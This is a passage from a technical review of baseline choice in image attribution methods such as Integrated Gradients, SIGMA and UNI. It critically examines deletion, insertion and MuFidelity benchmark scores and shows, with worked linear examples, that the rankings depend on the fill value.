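### Dropping the chosen baseline

Henry, Ruget and colleagues argued in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026) that any baseline the user chooses makes the explanation subjective. They also criticised IG² for needing a reference and a layer, and left it out of their comparison on vision transformers because it gave no meaningful heatmaps on them. Their method, SIGMA, needs only the photograph and the network.

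SIGMA starts at the photograph and looks for a way to make the network lose confidence. It assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel at random, which gives a pattern r. It then adds a small multiple c of the pattern to the current image ω, subtracts the same multiple from it, and compares the two confidences:

s = [f(ω + cr) − f(ω − cr)] / (2c)

If adding the pattern raises confidence, s is positive and SIGMA subtracts some of the pattern, and if adding it lowers confidence, SIGMA adds some. The new image is ω − a·s·r, where a is the step size. SIGMA repeats this with new patterns until confidence in the original class falls below 1%.

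At each step k, SIGMA also computes the ordinary gradient g_k with respect to the pixels and rescales it so that its entries add up to the drop in confidence:

SIGMA_i = Σ_k g_{k,i} × [f(ω_{k−1}) − f(ω_k)] / Σ_j g_{k,j}

Steps on a plateau therefore contribute little to the attributions. Because the path is random, Henry and colleagues average the results of seven runs and use the variation between runs to estimate how stable each pixel's attribution is.

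The method still has a baseline, although the user no longer chooses it. The attributions add up to the confidence at the photograph minus the confidence at the last image, so the last image plays the same role as black does in IG. Here too, a near-zero score for one class counts as an absence of features, which is a weak condition.

Completeness is also less informative for SIGMA than for IG. In IG it follows from the calculus, because each gradient is multiplied by the pixel's actual change. SIGMA omits that change and rescales the gradients to make the total correct, which would work equally well for random numbers whose sum isn't zero. Omitting the change lets dark pixels get credit, but the rescaling can go wrong when the gradients have mixed signs. For the logit 3x₁ − 4x₂, the gradients add up to −1. If the logit drops by 1 in a step, the formula as Henry and colleagues define it gives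 the first pixel −3 and the second 4, so the first pixel gets a negative attribution even though it raises the logit. Using confidence instead of the logit wouldn't help, since that multiplies both gradients by the same positive number.

The images at the end of SIGMA's paths also still show their objects. For a photograph of a goldfish, the network classified these images as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark or a hammerhead, although people could still recognise the goldfish. In a plot of the network's features, the images lay outside the clusters of their new classes. Henry and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks. They also retrained a baggage-scan classifier three times, each time with 500 altered images, and the version trained on SIGMA's images had the highest combined accuracy on clean, noisy and attacked scans. This suggests that the altered images still contain usable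 evidence for their original class, even though the first network gave that class almost no confidence.

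## Whether benchmark scores can show that one baseline is better

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a photograph, so researchers who propose a replacement for black usually defend it with benchmark scores. The common tests replace some of the pixels with substitute values, called the fill, and measure how the network's confidence changes. The fill is meant to represent an absence of features, as the baseline is in IG, so choosing it raises the same question about what counts as an absence.

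### How the tests work

A deletion test sorts the pixels by attribution and replaces them with the fill in batches, starting with the highest. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes a version that uses batches of 5% and compares each heatmap with random noise. After each batch, the test records the network's output for the class. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average output over all the steps. Lower scores are better, because confidence should fall quickly if the pixels with the highest attributions are the ones that matter.

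An insertion test starts from an image that consists entirely of fill and puts the photograph's pixels back, again starting with the highest attributions. Here high scores are good. Suppose that, with batches of 20%, the confidences are:

| Share of pixels replaced or put back | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.152 |
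| Insertion | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.696 |

Some researchers subtract the first score from the second, which gives 0.544 here. The two tests are closely related because, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out, inserting the k most important pixels produces the same image as deleting all the others.

Both tests use only the order of the pixels. MuFidelity also uses the sizes of the attributions. It picks a random subset S of the pixels, adds up their attributions A_i, replaces them and records the drop in confidence. After repeating this for many subsets, it computes the correlation

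μ = corr_S( Σ_{i∈S} A_i , F(x) − F(x with the pixels in S replaced) )

A value of 1 means that the summed attributions predict the drops perfectly, up to a scale factor and an added constant. Choi and colleagues use subsets of 25% of the pixels, which is 12,544 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. They don't state what they replace these pixels with.

### Scores from 2023

*Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* reports consistent gains over earlier methods on several datasets and models. For ImageNet, Akhtar and Jalwana used 2,500 images and subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score. These are their results for a ResNet-50, including an ablation that tests parts of their method separately:

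| Version | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise baseline | 0.2997 |
| Black baseline | 0.3711 |
| IG's baseline with their path filtering | 0.3809 |
| Baseline of the image's average pixel value | 0.4653 |
| Their baseline, in single form | 0.5254 |
| Their full method | 0.5311 |

The full method improves on black by 0.1600. Filtering the path features while keeping the black baseline adds only 0.0098. Switching to the method's own baseline adds 0.1543 over the unfiltered black version, or 0.1445 over the filtered one. The change of baseline accounts for at least 90% of the gain on this metric. This matters for the argument about valid path features, because filtering out the invalid ones barely improved the score.

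The average pixel value is a simple baseline that needs no search, yet it achieves 59% of the full method's gain over black. It would have an advantage if the test also filled deleted pixels with a colour close to the average. We work out the reason exactly for a linear model below.

### Scores from 2025

Choi and colleagues compared UNI with IG and five other methods. For deletion and insertion they averaged over 10,000 random images and used batches of 10%. The table gives their results for UNI and IG, with the spreads for MuFidelity:

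| Network | MuFidelity, UNI | MuFidelity, IG | Deletion, UNI / IG | Insertion, UNI / IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.12 ± 0.124 | 0.06 ± 0.068 | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.64 / 0.26 |
| EfficientNet-v2-s | 0.06 ± 0.046 | 0.05 ± 0.043 | 0.19 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.38 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.16 ± 0.115 | 0.11 ± 0.086 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.63 / 0.21 |
| VGG-16 | 0.18 ± 0.141 | 0.08 ± 0.066 | 0.08 / 0.12 | 0.56 / 0.37 |
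| ViT-B-16 | 0.15 ± 0.114 | 0.10 ± 0.074 | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.71 / 0.32 |
| Swin-T | 0.13 ± 0.100 | 0.09 ± 0.071 | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.68 / 0.28 |

UNI beats IG in every comparison. The spreads are large, so UNI may do worse than IG on many individual photographs, but they don't make the averages unreliable. If the spreads are standard deviations across photographs, the standard error of UNI's MuFidelity on ResNet-18 would be about 0.004 for a sample of 1,000, far less than the difference of 0.06 between UNI and IG.

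The MuFidelity scores are low for every method. Guided IG, which normally starts from black and changes only the path, has the highest score on ConvNeXt-T. Its score is a correlation of 0.18, which means that the attributions account for about 3% of the variation in the drops.

A more serious problem is that Choi and colleagues report absolute correlations, because methods can produce strong negative correlations as well as positive ones. A correlation of −0.5 means that the heatmap tends to assign higher values where the drops are smaller, but its absolute value is the same as that of +0.5.

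The spreads suggest that this may have happened often. If the signed correlations followed a normal distribution centred on zero, their absolute values would have a standard deviation 0.76 times their mean. For UNI on ViT-B-16, the ratio is also 0.76 (0.114/0.15). Across both methods and all the networks except ResNet-18, it lies between 0.72 and 0.86. The scores are therefore close to what we would see if the attributions predicted the drops in the wrong direction about as often as in the right one. Other distributions could produce similar ratios, so this doesn't prove that they did, but publishing the signed averages would settle the question.

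UNI's largest advantage is on the insertion test, in which Choi and colleagues insert pixels into "a featureless baseline". They don't say which image this was. If it was black, they relied on the assumption that black is featureless, which they dispute in the same paper. If it was UNI's own baseline, it was nearly a copy of the photograph, and putting pixels back would hardly change what a person sees.

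They also tested robustness by perturbing photographs slightly and measuring how much the heatmaps changed. Even in the final version, their two robustness tables have identical rows for ResNet-18 and Swin-T. Ten matching figures for two such different networks almost certainly come from a copying error, so those rows are unusable. Even correct figures would be weak evidence about the baseline, because a method that gave every photograph the same heatmap would be perfectly robust.

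### The winner depends on the fill

Take the logit 3x₁ − 4x₂ and the image (0.90, 0.10) from earlier. IG from black gives the two pixels 2.7 and −0.4, so a deletion test replaces the first pixel first. IG from white gives them −0.3 and 3.6, so the test starts with the second. Adding up the logits after the first and second replacements gives these deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Fill | Heatmap from a black baseline | Heatmap from a white baseline |
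|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.4 | 2.7 |
| White | 1.6 | −2.3 |

Each baseline wins when the fill has the same colour. The model, the image and the two heatmaps are the same in both rows.

This holds for every linear model. If pixel i has the weight w_i and the fill has the value v_i, replacing the pixel lowers the output by w_i(x_i − v_i), which is the pixel's attribution from IG with the fill as the baseline. Once the test replaces a pixel, the pixel stays replaced, so replacing the pixels with the largest drops first gives the lowest possible score. No other baseline can produce a better order than the fill. The fill also gets a perfect MuFidelity score, because the summed attributions equal the drops.

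Subtracting deletion from insertion doesn't help. Let T_k be the total drop from replacing the top k pixels. The output is F(x) − T_k after k deletions and F(v) + T_k after k insertions, so the difference is

2T_k − (F(x) − F(v))

The last part is the same for every heatmap, so in a linear model all three scores rank the heatmaps in the same order under a given fill.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024; preprint online December 2025) studies this dependence in theory and in experiments. It proves that four methods give the best possible deletion order for a linear model when the fill is zero: IG, gradient × input, occlusion (which replaces parts of the image and records the drop in the output) and RISE (which averages the outputs for many randomly masked copies).

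They also claim that if the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixels instead, the plain gradient gives the best order. This has the wrong sign, because the negative gradient gives the best order. For the score 2x₁ + x₂, the noise raises the first pixel's contribution by 1 on average and the second's by 0.5. The gradient puts the first pixel first, so the total rise in the score is 1 after one pixel and 1.5 after both. In the reverse order it is 0.5 and then 1.5, which is better because the score is lower after the first pixel. Their wider point still holds, because the best order with noise depends only on the weights, whereas with a zero fill it also depends on the pixel values.

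In their main experiment, Picard and colleagues ran more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and scored the methods with eleven fills. These included zero, random colours, two kinds of noise, average colours and several ways of shuffling the image. The deletion ranking changed considerably with the fill, and also did so on a vision transformer with nine fills. They plot the rankings but don't summarise the changes in a number, such as the average correlation between the rankings from two fills.

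Picard and colleagues also tested the insertion-minus-deletion score, which other researchers had proposed in 2024 to make rankings more stable. The rankings of twelve methods still changed across ten fills. Picard and colleagues suggest that the earlier tests looked stable because they lacked fills that remove a lot of information. Akhtar and Jalwana's results use the same kind of difference, so we can't assume that their ranking would hold under other fills.

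Real networks aren't linear, so a baseline that matches the fill doesn't have to score best, but the ablation tests in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also suggest that matching helps. The tests used Inception V4 heatmaps for 1,000 correctly classified images and replaced the top pixels with either an average value or a blurred version. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test replaced pixels by blurring them. The article raises the question of whether uniform noise would likewise gain from a noise fill, but leaves that experiment to others.

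A second test in the article replaced a box around the heatmap's centre of mass. All the baselines scored about the same and only slightly better than random noise, possibly because the object is usually near the middle of the photograph. Since this test barely distinguishes a heatmap from noise, it can't be expected to show that one baseline is better than another.

### Images unlike the training data

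A photograph with a third of its pixels replaced is unlike anything in the training set. Confidence may fall because the heatmap marked important pixels or because the network handles such images badly. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used random masking as a control to show this problem, with both a zero fill and a noise fill. It concludes that scattering isolated holes across a photograph lowers performance by more than the loss of the pixels' information would explain. Jain and colleagues had found something similar with blacked-out patches.

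*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) fills in removed pixels from their surroundings, so that they don't leave obvious holes. On a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50, the network's score fell faster at first with IG than with the two other methods tested, then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which it says don't affect the other two methods. If that is right, part of IG's early success comes from changes that confuse the network rather than from removing the evidence it used.

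One remedy is to replace the pixels in the training images too and train a new network on them, so that the altered images are no longer unfamiliar. However, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains that this can give a correct heatmap a poor score. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. A heatmap that highlights the first is correct, but once that feature is removed, a new network can learn from the second and do just as well, so the heatmap looks wrong.

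The article also notes that the images on IG's own path lie outside the training data. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects the tests but trusts IG, though it doesn't make the test scores easier to interpret.

Insertion may be affected more than deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because insertion starts from an arbitrary image, pure black in that paper, which probably influences the score. It also says that insertion favours spread-out heatmaps, while deletion favours ones that pick out important regions sharply. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each image was by the distance between its activations and those of the nearest ordinary image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the usual range, while most of the deletion score came from images within it.

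Insertion rankings nevertheless changed less with the fill, at least on the ResNet-50. Picard and colleagues explain that any heatmap scores well on insertion if it quickly makes the image recognisable to the network again, whatever the starting fill. A ranking can therefore be stable across fills without measuring what it is meant to measure.

### Looking for a better fill

A good fill should remove information without making the image too unusual, but Picard and colleagues found that, among the common fills, those that lowered the logits more also took the images further from the training data. Similarly, *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports that filling segments of a photograph with their own average colours hid less from the classifier than filling them all with a single colour, whichever colour was used. The difference grew as the segments became smaller,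 because a small segment is already close to a uniform colour.

Generative models can fill removed regions more naturally, but they may restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A deletion test removes the snow first, and the generative model replaces it with more snow.

Their own proposal is an image that produces zero activations in the network's penultimate layer, just before the logits. They keep the strength of each spatial frequency fixed at the dataset's average, so that the result has some of the statistics of a photograph, and adjust the phases φ, which determine where the patterns fall:

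φ* = argmin_φ ‖f_ℓ(𝓕⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))‖²

Here r contains the fixed strengths, 𝓕⁻¹ turns frequencies back into pixels, and f_ℓ is the network up to the penultimate layer. The images they obtained differ greatly between networks, and this fill gave a better trade-off than the others on their measures.

The fill still isn't neutral in every sense. With zero activations, the logits equal the last layer's biases. If those are 1 and 0 in a two-class network, the network gives the fill a confidence of 0.73 for the first class. The search may also stop before the activations reach zero. Using the same image as the IG baseline would bring back the matching problem from the linear model.

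### High scores for baselines with features

Deletion, insertion and MuFidelity score heatmaps, so they test a baseline only through the heatmap it produces. A baseline full of features can produce a heatmap that scores well. The best score in the 2023 table belongs to a method whose baseline has nearly the same logits as the photograph, so it is hardly featureless for the network. UNI also scores better than black, but its baseline lowers the network's confidence. The two methods rely on incompatible ideas of absence, so scoring better than black can't show that either idea is right.

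The scores do support narrower claims. If blacking out the pixels that one heatmap ranks highest lowers confidence faster than doing the same for another heatmap, the first is better at finding pixels whose blackening changes the output. This can help someone learn how a network reacts to blacked-out regions. The claim should state that the pixels were replaced with black, and it applies only to the networks and photographs tested.

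A stronger comparison would score every baseline under every fill and report all the results. If a baseline scored best only when the fill resembled it, the linear example would be a likely explanation. If it also scored best under fills that resembled other baselines, that would be much stronger evidence that its heatmaps are useful in general. Testing whether the baseline is featureless would still require running the network on the baseline itself and examining the whole output. Picard and colleagues did this for eight fills with a ResNet-50 and found that the network confidently predicted a class for most of them.
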